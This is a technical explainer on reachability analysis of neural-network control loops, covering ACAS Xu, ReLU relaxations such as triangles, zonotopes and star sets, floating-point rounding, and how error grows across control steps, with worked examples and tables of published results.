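# Approximation error in reachability analysis of neural network controllers

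## The control loop and the errors in analysing it

Reachability analysis is a formal verification technique, used to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification. An analyst models a machine with equations, specifies the states it may start in, and computes a set that contains every state it can reach afterwards. If that set contains no dangerous state, the machine is safe. Since about 2018, researchers have applied the technique to machines controlled by neural networks, including a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The computed set is nearly always too large, because an exact analysis of the network and the physics together is infeasible. Computers also round numbers, both when computing the proof and when running the network, and this rounding can invalidate a proof that would be correct in exact arithmetic.

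### The closed loop

The physical system under control is the plant. Its state $s(t)$ is a list of real numbers, such as positions, headings and speeds, which change continuously according to a differential equation. The controller works in cycles of fixed length $T$, the control steps. In each cycle it samples the state, runs a neural network on the sample, and turns the network's outputs into a command. The plant receives that command unchanged for the length of one control step:

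$$\dot{s}(t) = f(s(t), u_j) \quad \text{for } jT \le t < (j+1)T.$$

Between samples the plant keeps moving and nothing corrects the command.

Models of the loop differ in when a command takes effect. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) applies each command at the instant the sample it is based on is taken. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) allows the controller up to a full period to compute, so the command $u_{j+1}$ is computed from the sample $s(jT)$ but takes effect at $(j+1)T$. With a period of one second, the measurement behind a command is almost two seconds old just before the next command replaces it.

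Both models are deterministic, and only the initial state is uncertain. If $f$ is well behaved (Clavière and colleagues require its slope with respect to the state to be bounded), the differential equation has exactly one solution within each control step. Joining these solutions end to end gives exactly one trajectory for each initial state.

### What an over-approximation proves

The reachable set $R_t$ contains all states that the closed loop can be in at time $t$ if it starts in a given initial set. The system is safe during a period if the union $R$ of the reachable sets over that period contains no state from the set $E$ of unsafe states.

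Computing $R$ exactly is usually infeasible. Clavière and colleagues note that the safety question is undecidable when the plant is nonlinear, whatever the controller, so no algorithm can settle every case. Discrete-time loops are more tractable, and *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) notes that the exact problem can be written as an optimisation problem, with integer variables if the network uses ReLU activations, $\max(0, x)$. Solving it still takes so much computation that most users turn to approximate methods.

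These methods compute an over-approximation, a set $\tilde{R}$ that contains $R$ and usually some states that cannot occur. Xiang and Johnson prove that the system is safe if $\tilde{R}$ does not overlap the unsafe set $E$, since any state that was both reachable and unsafe would lie in both sets. The same reasoning applies to systems that must also reach a goal, for which *Closing the Loop* (2026) adds the condition that the whole over-approximation lies inside the goal set at some moment. Partial overlap with the goal set is not enough, because the true states might be in the part of the over-approximation outside it.

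If the computed bounds include unsafe states, the system may still be safe. Suppose a vehicle's distance from a wall actually stays between 3 and 5 metres. Bounds of 1 and 6 metres are loose, but they still prove that the vehicle never touches the wall. Bounds of −1 and 7 metres don't settle the question, because they would also be correct for a vehicle that does hit the wall. Proving that a system is unsafe requires an actual trajectory into the unsafe set.

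By the usual definitions, given in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), a verification method is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. For control loops, a sound method never declares an unsafe system safe, and a complete one declares every safe system safe. Either property is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Szász and colleagues observe that a program that searches for a counterexample and declares the system safe if it finds none is complete, provided that it searches on the implementation in use. However, a failed search is weak evidence of safety. Reachability analysis with over-approximations is sound but not complete.

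Both properties hold only relative to a stated model. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) proves its method sound for a system that rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before the network runs, and warns that proving the rounded system safe does not imply that the original system is safe.

### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the system in Bak and Tran's title, has served as a test case for much of this research. It is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft, and it tells an aircraft (the ownship) whether and how to turn when another aircraft (the intruder) comes near. Its designers computed the right advice in advance by dynamic programming, which works backwards from outcomes to the value of each decision. They stored the result as a table with a score for every combination of state and action.

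The table was too large for older avionics hardware. According to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, such hardware could be expected to hold less than about 120 megabytes, while the table originally took up hundreds of gigabytes and still took up more than 2 gigabytes after downsampling by a factor of 180. They therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. Most verification papers study a later version, which replaces the single network with 45 smaller ones that together need less than 3 megabytes.

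*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes these 45 networks. Each has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in all and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds) determine which network runs. When both aircraft fly at the same altitude, that time is zero, so only five of the networks can run.

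Each network has five outputs, one score per action. The actions, which the aviation literature calls advisories, are a strong left turn at 3 degrees per second, a weak left turn at 1.5, "clear of conflict" (no turn), a weak right turn at 1.5 and a strong right turn at 3. The controller runs once per second and picks the action with the lowest score. Julian and colleagues used the opposite convention, where the highest score is chosen. The analysis aims to rule out near mid-air collisions, which Bak and Tran define as a horizontal separation of less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) with no vertical separation.

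Because the system selects the action with the lowest score, small numerical changes can alter its choice. Its sensitivity depends on the action margin, the difference between the two lowest scores, which Julian and colleagues found to be small in many states of the original table. When they trained a network to minimise the squared error of its scores, it reproduced the table's turn advisories in only 72 to 74% of cases. A training objective that penalised errors more heavily when they risked reordering the actions raised this to between 90 and 94%. The analysis checks whether the trained networks themselves keep the aircraft apart, so their remaining disagreement with the table is not a verification error.

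### Why checking one network call is not enough

Most work on these networks has examined one network call at a time. Katz and colleagues, for instance, proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" for an intruder directly ahead within a certain range of positions and speeds. Such a property restricts the outputs for a region of inputs but does not include aircraft dynamics, so a turn that begins early enough to satisfy the property may still be too slow to clear the intruder's path.

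Another difficulty is that the controller runs again one second later and may reverse the turn. The previous advisory determines which network is used, so a different network may make the new decision. Proving properties of each network separately does not show how a sequence of their decisions affects the aircraft. Bak and Tran analysed the whole loop and found collisions.

The failure of a single-call property also does not show that the loop is dangerous. Katz and colleagues tested whether "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. The property failed for 35 networks, but they later judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. Clavière and colleagues see a more general obstacle to checking each call, which is that a network learns from examples, and examples do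 not fully specify correct behaviour. The requirement that two aircraft stay 500 feet apart is easy to write down, but it applies to the loop rather than to a single call.

### Four sources of error

An analysis of the loop alternates between the network and the plant. It bounds the network's outputs over the current set of states, derives the commands those outputs allow, bounds the plant's motion under those commands for one control step, and repeats from the enlarged set. Error enters this procedure at four places.

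The analysis must bound the network's outputs for infinitely many inputs at once. Clavière and colleagues enclose the inputs in a box, a product of intervals, and propagate it through the layers with a tool that tracks intervals and some of the dependencies between them. The resulting bounds contain every true output, but they become looser when a ReLU may be on for one part of the box and off for another.

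**Bounding the plant's motion.** A nonlinear differential equation rarely has a closed-form solution, so Clavière and colleagues use validated simulation, which integrates the equation numerically and bounds the integration error. It produces one box containing the states reachable at any time during the control step, and a tighter box for those reachable at its end. The first box is necessary because the system can enter and leave an unsafe state between samples. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 700 and 600 feet per second cross a collision circle 1,000 feet wide in under 0.8 seconds, so a check once per second could miss the crossing. Bak and Tran check only once per second, which makes their proofs sound for a discrete-time version of the problem.

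**Rounding in the verifier.** The verifier is also a program, and it can make rounding errors. Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex in double-precision floating point because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 of the algorithm's basic steps and rebuilt the working equations if it exceeded $10^{-6}$. This made the results more credible, but they state that it does not guarantee soundness. Other verifiers remove the problem by computing with exact fractions, or by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

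**Rounding in the deployed network.** Most proofs concern the real-arithmetic network, the mathematical function defined by the weights. The aircraft runs the deployed network, which rounds after nearly every operation and whose output can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Szász and colleagues stress that a more exact verifier does not solve this problem, because it only bounds the real-arithmetic network more accurately.

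### False alarms and false proofs

As long as the bounds on the network and the plant are sound, these errors can only enlarge the computed set. The enlarged set may touch the unsafe region when no real trajectory does, which causes a false alarm, but enlargement can never hide a true violation.

Over-approximation can cause a false alarm even at time zero. Clavière and colleagues let the intruder start anywhere on a circle of radius 8,000 feet around the ownship. The smallest box around that circle also contains the ownship at its centre, so an analysis that starts from this single box reports a possible collision before anything has moved. They avoided this by cutting the starting positions and headings into 198,764 pieces and subdividing any piece for which the proof failed, at most twice. After 12 days of computation, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the initial states. The other 9.7%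 are undecided, because the over-approximation alone cannot distinguish real collisions from false alarms.

Rounding error that the analysis leaves out is more dangerous, because it can act in either direction. Rounding in the verifier can make the computed set slightly too small, so that it misses a reachable state. Rounding in the deployed network can take the real system outside a set that is correct for the same network in real arithmetic. In either case, the analysis may produce a false proof that the running system is safe.

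The best evidence that a certificate can fail for the deployed network, even when the mathematics is correct and the verifier is flawless, comes from image classifiers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a program that certifies that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a given distance of an image. The program has a machine-checked proof and computes in exact fractions, so the verifier introduces no rounding error. Murray still found certified inputs with neighbours inside the certified distance that the deployed network classified differently. The distances were tiny, between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the distances normally used, 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no such case in networks trained in the ordinary way.

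The danger is therefore real but usually small, and the slack in an over-approximation will often absorb it. Murray attributes the clean result at normal distances to tiny rounding errors and to certificates that mostly had room to spare, but the certifier had checked neither. Better analysis also reduces that room. Finer subdivision and tighter bounds turn false alarms into proofs by shrinking the surplus around the true set, which leaves less slack to cover unaccounted rounding error. The dependable remedy is to bound the rounding error and add it to the computed set. Rounding then becomes one more over-approximation, which can at worst cause another false alarm.

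## How ReLU activations loosen the bounds on a network's output

Bounding a network's outputs over a set of inputs introduces error even when the arithmetic is exact. A ReLU network alternates between affine steps, which multiply a vector by a weight matrix and add a constant vector, and ReLU steps, which replace every negative entry with zero. Several set representations can be carried through affine steps without error. ReLUs are harder to handle exactly, but only some of them cause error for any given input set.

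### Affine pieces

Take a network with one hidden layer, $N(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$. For any particular input, each neuron is either on, so that its input passes through unchanged, or off, so that it outputs zero. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For every input with this on/off pattern,

$$N(x) = W_2 D (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

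which is affine in $x$. The inputs that share the pattern satisfy one linear inequality per neuron, so they fill a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. The same holds for deeper networks, because under a fixed pattern in the earlier layers the input to each later neuron is also affine in $x$. A ReLU network is therefore affine on each of many polyhedral regions, and neighbouring pieces agree where they meet.

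A network with $N$ ReLUs has $2^N$ activation patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network. Most of these patterns cannot occur for any input. For example, the 50 neurons in the first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network have about $10^{15}$ patterns. But the network has only five inputs, and 50 hyperplanes divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions, so at most that many of the layer's patterns can occur.

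A neuron that is on for the whole input set, or off for the whole set, acts as an affine function there. A method that represents affine steps exactly can therefore introduce error only at unstable neurons, which are on for some inputs in the set and off for others.

### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a neuron's input $x$ lies in the range $[l, u]$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. The graph of $y = \max(0, x)$ over this range is a bent line from $(l, 0)$ through $(0, 0)$ to $(u, u)$. The smallest convex set that contains it is the triangle with those three corners, which three inequalities describe:

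$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u(x - l)}{u - l}.$$

The triangle relaxation replaces the ReLU with these inequalities. Because they are all linear, linear programming, a standard and fairly fast optimisation method, can find the largest and smallest values they allow for any output.

The error is the vertical distance between the upper edge of the triangle and the true output. To the left of zero the true output is 0 and the upper edge rises with $x$, so the distance grows. To the right of zero the distance is $-l(u - x)/(u - l)$, which shrinks as $x$ grows. The largest gap is therefore at $x = 0$:

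$$\text{gap} = \frac{-lu}{u - l}.$$

For $l = -1$ and $u = 3$ the gap is $3/4 = 0.75$. The neuron outputs 0 when its input is 0, but the relaxation allows any output up to 0.75. Halving both bounds, to $[-0.5, 1.5]$, halves the gap to 0.375.

Cutting the original range into two pieces reduces the error even further. A cut at the midpoint gives $[-1, 1]$, with a gap of 0.5, and $[1, 3]$, where the neuron is stable and the gap is zero. A cut at 0 makes the neuron stable on both sides and removes the error.

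Each gap enters the next layer multiplied by a weight, which widens the ranges there. The wider ranges enlarge the gaps of neurons that are already unstable and can make a stable neuron look unstable.

### Lost dependency between neurons

The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes the absolute value of $x$, so on $[-1, 1]$ its outputs fill the range $[0, 1]$. Plain interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, giving $[0, 1]$ for both, and adds the two ranges to get $[0, 2]$. An output of 2 would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at once, but the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same input. Verification researchers call this problem "lost dependency".

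The triangle relaxation preserves the neurons' shared dependence on $x$, because its upper bounds are functions of $x$. For $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, they are $y_1 \le (x+1)/2$ for the first neuron and $y_2 \le (-x+1)/2$ for the second. Adding them cancels $x$ and gives $y_1 + y_2 \le 1$. Both outputs are also at least 0, so the relaxation gives exactly $[0, 1]$ for the sum.

The looser bound can also make a stable neuron appear unstable. If the next neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.5 - |x|)$, its true input lies in $[0.5, 1.5]$, so it is stable. But the interval bound of $[0, 2]$ on $|x|$ gives an input range of $[-0.5, 1.5]$, so an analysis would treat the neuron as unstable and add an unnecessary gap of 0.375.

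The triangle relaxation also loses some dependency, because it treats each neuron's output separately once $x$ is given. For example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - x$ is zero everywhere, but at $x = 0$ the relaxation allows each ReLU any output between 0 and 0.5, independently of the other, so it bounds the function only by $[-0.5, 0.5]$.

### What each representation keeps

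**Interval propagation** stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. To bound a weighted sum from below, it combines the lower bounds of terms with positive weights and the upper bounds of terms with negative weights. It takes about as much computation as two runs of the network. It computes the exact output range of a single ReLU from its input range, so its error arises in the affine steps, where it discards every relation between neurons. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) gives a simple example in which $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ and intervals bound $x - x$, which is always 0, by $[-2, 2]$.

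**Symbolic intervals** bound each neuron's value below and above by affine expressions in the network's inputs. Wang, Pei and colleagues introduced them in 2018 in the tool ReluVal. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)$ on $[-1, 1]$, both neurons are stable, so the $x$ terms cancel and the result is exactly 1, whereas plain intervals give $[-1, 3]$. At an unstable neuron, ReluVal replaces the lower expression with 0 and, if the upper expression can be negative, replaces it with its maximum. These replacements discard dependencies on the inputs, so ReluVal still gives $[0, 2]$ for the absolute-value network. The same group's later tool, Neurify, uses sloping bounds at unstable neurons and obtains $[0, 1]$.

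**Zonotopes** write each neuron's value as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, which are variables that range over $[-1, 1]$:

$$x_i = \beta_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\epsilon_j, \qquad -1 \le \epsilon_j \le 1.$$

Neurons that depend on the same input share noise symbols, so affine steps are exact. Zonotopes are always symmetric about their centre, which rules out a triangle. At an unstable neuron the verifier uses a parallelogram instead, as Lemesle and colleagues describe. With $g$ for the gap and a new symbol $\epsilon_{\text{new}}$, the output is

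$$y = \frac{u}{u-l}\,x + \frac{g}{2} + \frac{g}{2}\,\epsilon_{\text{new}}.$$

The parallelogram has twice the area of the triangle and includes negative outputs that a ReLU cannot produce, down to −0.75 for the range $[-1, 3]$. But its bounds take very little computation, because they are the constant plus or minus the sum of the weights' absolute values.

**Star sets** add linear inequalities to this description. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) defines a star as all points $c + V\alpha$ whose coefficients satisfy $C\alpha \le d$. Any bounded convex polyhedron can be written this way. An affine step changes only $c$ and $V$, while intersecting the star with a half-space only adds an inequality. Each unstable neuron adds one variable and the three inequalities of the triangle. A five-dimensional box starts with five variables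 and ten inequalities, so even if all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, the final star would have 305 variables and 910 inequalities.

The drawback is that finding each neuron's range now requires solving linear programs. PyRAT, a verifier by Lemesle and colleagues, encodes the same triangle with constrained zonotopes but avoids exact linear programming by attaching a multiplier to each inequality. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the search for good ones can stop early and the result will still be sound.

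On $[-1, 1]$ the methods give these ranges for three small networks:

| Method | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0 |
| Intervals | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| Symbolic intervals (ReluVal) | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| Zonotopes | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Stars with triangles | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] |

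### Exact analysis by splitting

Stars also support an exact analysis. At an unstable neuron, the algorithm of Tran and colleagues cuts the star into a part where the neuron's input is non-negative and a part where it is negative. It leaves the first part unchanged and sets the neuron's coordinate to zero in the second. The neuron is stable on each part, so no relaxation is needed, and the output set is a union of stars, one for each on/off pattern that occurs. If some of these stars reach the unsafe region, their inequalities identify every input responsible, because the variables $\alpha$ still refer to the original input set.

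In the worst case, $N$ neurons produce $2^N$ stars, and even small networks can reach this kind of growth. For example, the function $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ folds the interval $[0, 1]$ in half and stretches it back to full length. Only its second neuron is unstable, but composing $k$ copies gives a function with $2^k$ affine pieces. Lemesle and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm avoids an exponential worst case.

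Real networks are often much easier to analyze. For one ACAS Xu network and one input set, Tran and colleagues obtained 421 stars. They then tested a modified property that the network violates, found that 60 of the stars reached the unsafe region, and took about one second to compute the complete set of inputs that cause the violation.

### The star-set experiments on ACAS Xu

Tran and colleagues compared exact and approximate methods on 17 checks, each testing a property from Katz and colleagues on a single ACAS Xu network. One check tests a bound on the score of "clear of conflict" for a distant, slow intruder. Five test whether this advisory never gets the worst score in the same situation, and eleven test whether the network never selects it for an intruder directly ahead. The property holds in all 17 checks, so every failure to prove it is a false alarm. DeepPoly, one of the methods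 compared, keeps the upper edge of the triangle but only one of its two lower edges.

| Method | Properties proved | Time per check (s) | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 5 of 17 | 0.05–0.10 | 1 |
| DeepPoly's relaxation | 6 of 17 | 5.3–6.4 | 1 |
| Approximate stars | 14 of 17 | 5.5–13.8 | 1 |
| Exact stars | 17 of 17 | 6.3–1,481 | 90 |

DeepPoly's relaxation took about as long as approximate stars but proved fewer than half as many properties, mostly because it is looser. The three properties that approximate stars failed to prove all concern the worst score for a distant intruder at any bearing and heading, which is a large input set.

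Reluplex, the exact verifier of Katz and colleagues, also proved all 17 properties, in 42 to 5,986 seconds. Exact stars were about 19 times faster on average, but much of this speedup came from parallel computing, which Reluplex did not use. In a test on one network, exact stars took 790 seconds on a single core and Reluplex took 653. With ten cores, exact stars took 80 seconds, because the cores can process separate stars without communicating. Approximate stars, running on one core, were about 118 times faster than Reluplex on average.

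Later work found the same trade-off. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023), exact star analysis timed out on three networks for the worst-score property, even with a limit of 48 hours per experiment, while the approximate analysis could prove only some of the cases. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that another exact method, which represents each polytope by its faces, outperformed exact stars on ACAS Xu.

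Tran and colleagues also measured tightness on image classifiers with 784 inputs, by finding the largest change to every pixel for which each method could still prove that the classification stays the same. For a network with 140 neurons in five layers, zonotopes certified changes of up to 0.0046 and approximate stars up to 0.0048. The exact method certified 0.0058 before it ran out of memory, so approximate stars missed at least a sixth of the true tolerance. On networks with 250 to 4,000 neurons, the exact method exceeded its one-hour limit, so the true tolerance is unknown.

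### Combining relaxation with splitting

Current verifiers start with a relaxation that is quick to compute and split the problem only when the proof fails, a strategy called branch and bound. They can split an unstable neuron at zero, or they can split the input set, which narrows the ranges of many neurons at once. Lemesle and colleagues compared these options on the standard set of 186 ACAS Xu checks, with one processor thread and a limit of 116 seconds per check. Hybrid zonotopes, the last method in their comparison, represent every on/off pattern exactly with binary variables and rely on an integer-programming solver for the search.

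| Method | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 4 | 13 | 169 | 27 |
| Constrained zonotopes (triangles) | 42 | 13 | 131 | 137 |
| Zonotopes, splitting inputs | 133 | 45 | 8 | 3,377 |
| Triangles, splitting inputs | 138 | 47 | 1 | 2,921 |
| Triangles, splitting neurons | 83 | 42 | 61 | 11,022 |
| Hybrid zonotopes (exact) | 22 | 14 | 150 | 18,184 |

Without input splitting, the triangle relaxation's two extra inequalities raised the number of proofs from 4 to 42. Input splitting mattered more than the choice of relaxation. The exact encoding settled few checks within the time limit. On a network with only 75 hidden neurons, however, it was the fastest method that proved all four properties, taking 6 seconds while the others that proved all four took at least 95.

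Input splitting works well here because the networks have only five inputs. On an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, triangle relaxation alone proved 8 of 100 properties. Adding input splitting proved no more, while adding neuron splitting raised the total to 32.

Another approach is to improve the relaxation itself. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses quadratic constraints. Some of them cover a block of ReLUs together, which addresses the dependency that is lost when each ReLU is relaxed with its own triangle. Combined with input splitting, the method proved three of the ACAS Xu properties on every network to which they apply.

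The best tools now settle most standard problems. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The tool bounds each unstable ReLU from above by the upper edge of the triangle and from below by a line $y \ge ax$, which is valid for any slope $a$ between 0 and 1. It tunes the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound, and splits the problem into cases when that is not enough. It runs efficiently on graphics processors because it mostly avoids linear programs.

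Ladner and colleagues also report results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and applies similar relaxations but never splits. It proved 544 properties. Splitting probably explains much of the difference, but SuperSimple was also entered in fewer benchmarks and ran without a graphics processor. The competition's ACAS Xu problems are the same 186 checks, and each covers a single network call rather than the whole loop.

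### Exact reachable sets for a linear plant

For some control loops the reachable set can in principle be exact as well. Suppose the plant is linear, so that each control step computes $x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k$ from the state $x_k$ and the command $u_k$, and a ReLU network computes the command. Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, start from a star of states $c + V\alpha$ and split it until the network is affine on each piece. On piece $j$ the commands are $c_j + V_j\alpha$, with the same variables $\alpha$ as the states. Each value of $\alpha$ therefore fixes both a state and the command issued in that state, and the next states are

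$$(Ac + Bc_j) + (AV + BV_j)\,\alpha,$$

subject to the inequalities of piece $j$. The result is again a star, and the union over all pieces is exactly the next reachable set. A method that stores states and commands as separate sets has to combine every state with every command, including pairs that never occur together.

If a linear plant moves continuously while the controller holds each command constant, its sampled states satisfy an equation of the same form, so the argument covers them too. Between samples, the states follow curves, and a finite number of stars generally cannot describe all of these states exactly. The number of stars can also multiply at every control step.

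Tran, Cai and colleagues tested the method on an emergency braking system. The system's state is the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, and each control step lasts a fifteenth of a second. The controller has hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons, and a second network with 80 neurons converts its braking force into an acceleration. The car started 97 to 97.5 metres from the obstacle at 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. The exact analysis took 12 seconds for 5 control steps and 831 seconds for 50.

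A faster version took 104 seconds for 50 steps. It still analysed the networks exactly, without triangles, but enclosed all the stars in one box after each control step. Its bounds were almost identical to the exact ones for 45 steps and only slightly looser in the last five. Interval and polyhedron methods that separated states from commands became too loose to use after two steps. The analysis is exact only with respect to a linear model that the researchers fitted to a driving simulator. The narrow initial set helped to limit the splitting.

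With a nonlinear plant, the analysis can still treat the network exactly, but it has to over-approximate the plant's motion. Tran, Cai and colleagues did this for an adaptive cruise controller over 50 control steps, with ten ranges of starting positions for the car ahead. They proved safety for all ten ranges with a network of 100 neurons, but for only five with a network of 200. Random simulations found no violation in any of the ranges, so the five unproven cases may well be false alarms.

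## How error grows from one control step to the next

Each control step of a reachability analysis starts from the previous step's over-approximation, so it carries earlier errors forward and adds new ones. The total error may level off or grow rapidly, depending mainly on whether the control loop brings nearby states closer together or drives them apart. A simple recursion describes this growth when the controller outputs a continuous command, such as a force or a steering rate.

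### The error recursion

Let $F$ map the state at one sample to the state at the next, through the network and then the plant. Suppose $F$ expands distances by at most a factor of $L$, so that $\|F(x) - F(y)\| \le L\|x - y\|$. Let $e(k)$ be the largest distance, after $k$ control steps, from a state in the computed set to the nearest reachable state, and let $d$ bound the error the analysis adds in one step.

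Take any state $z$ in the next computed set. It lies within $d$ of $F(y)$ for some $y$ in the current computed set. Some reachable state $x$ lies within $e(k)$ of $y$, so $F(y)$ lies within $L\,e(k)$ of $F(x)$, which is reachable one step later. In the worst case, therefore,

$$e(k+1) = L\,e(k) + d.$$

If the initial error is zero and $L \ne 1$, the solution is

$$e(k) = d\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1}.$$

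With $L = 1.2$ and $d = 0.01$, the error after 20 steps is about 1.87, or 187 times the error of a single step. With $L = 0.9$ and the same $d$, the error never exceeds $d/(1 - L) = 0.1$. With $L = 1$, it grows linearly to 0.2 after 20 steps.

When $L$ is above 1, analyzing each step more accurately only slightly delays the growth of the error. Halving $d$ to 0.005 halves the step-20 error of 1.87, but the error still passes 1.87 by step 24. Reducing $L$ from 1.2 to 1.1 instead cuts the error at step 20 to 0.57.

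In practice $d$ is not constant. A wider set loosens the bounds on the network, and the plant's equations also curve more over it. If the added error is $d_0 + c\,e(k)$, the recursion becomes $e(k+1) = (L + c)\,e(k) + d_0$. A loop with $L = 0.9$ and $c = 0.3$ then has the same growth factor, 1.2, as the unstable example, even though its real trajectories converge. This is why computed bounds can explode while every simulation settles down. (The recursion also requires a finite $L$, which a controller that jumps between discrete actions does not have at its action boundaries.)

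### Wrapping and the lost link between state and command

Storing the set as a box can raise the growth factor even if every other calculation is exact. Suppose a plant rotates its two-dimensional state by 45 degrees in each control step. Rotation preserves distances, so $L = 1$. A square with half-width 1 turns into a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond has half-width $\sqrt{2}$. The next step rotates that box and encloses it again. After 20 steps the half-width is $\sqrt{2}^{\,20} = 1{,}024$, although no coordinate of any reachable state exceeds 1.42. The width this adds at each step, known as the wrapping effect, is proportional to the size of the set, so it acts like a larger $L$ rather than a larger $d$.

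A related problem arises when one tool analyses the network, another analyses the plant, and they exchange only boxes. Let the plant be $x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k)$ and the controller $u = -0.5x$, so that the state halves at every step. For states in $[-1, 1]$ the network tool returns the exact range of commands, $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The plant tool adds the two intervals and gets $[-1.5, 1.5]$. The upper end combines the state 1 with the command 0.5, but in that state the controller issues −0.5. Both tools compute correctly, but the boxes don't record how the command depends on the state, so the analysis loses the feedback that stabilises the loop. The computed interval therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 per step instead of halving. After ten steps its half-width is about 58, while the true half-width is about 0.001.

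*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this error growth on a plant with two state variables and a network that mixes ReLU and tanh activations. With interval bounds on the commands, the computed sets grew until they exceeded the tool's tolerance at 25 control steps. A method that kept track of how the commands depend on the state proved that the same system reaches its goal after 35 steps.

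### Approximating the controller as a function

The remedy is to bound the command by a function of the state. For a controller $\kappa$ and a set of states $X$, the analyst finds a polynomial $P$ and an error bound $\varepsilon$ such that

$$\kappa(x) \in P(x) + [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon] \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

In the example above, $P(x) = -0.5x$ turns the plant's equation into $x(k+1) = 0.5x(k)$ plus an error of at most $\varepsilon$. The growth factor is 0.5 again, and the approximation error contributes only to $d$.

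Polynomials suit this purpose because many tools for analyzing the plant already use Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the remaining error, such as $-0.5x^2 + 3x + [-0.1, 0.1]$ for $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. The tool Flow\* describes the states at each time as a Taylor model whose variables stand for the initial state. Substituting this Taylor model into $P$ expresses the command in the same variables, so the analysis keeps track of which states produce each command.

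**Bernstein polynomials.** ReachNN constructs $P$ from values of the network on a grid. For one input, scaled to $[0, 1]$, the Bernstein polynomial of degree $n$ is

$$B_n(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \kappa\!\left(\tfrac{k}{n}\right) \binom{n}{k} x^k (1-x)^{n-k}.$$

The method only requires running the network, so it works with any mix of activations as long as the network's slope is bounded. If $\Lambda$ bounds the slope, the network has $m$ inputs, and the longest side of the input box is $w$, the error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\Lambda w \sqrt{m/n}$. This bound shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the degree $n$. For $\Lambda = 10$, $w = 0.1$ and two inputs, the error is at most 0.41 at degree 3 and 0.20 at degree 12.

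Huang and colleagues obtain a tighter bound by sampling. They cut the box into cells, measure the difference between $P$ and the network at the centre of each cell, and add $\Lambda$ times the cell's diagonal to cover the points in between. This gives a proven bound rather than a statistical estimate, because the slope bound limits how much either function can change within a cell. But the number of cells rises steeply with the number of inputs. Limiting the added term to 0.01 takes about 20,000 cells in the two-input example and 1.6 billion with four inputs of the same width.

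Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) fit a polynomial to sampled outputs of a ReLU network by regression and bound its largest deviation from the network by optimisation. Their tool, Sherlock, was much faster than ReachNN on the ReLU controllers that both could handle. On one plant, Sherlock took 41 seconds and ReachNN took 3,184. Sherlock handles only one network output at a time and is practical only with few inputs and low polynomial degrees.

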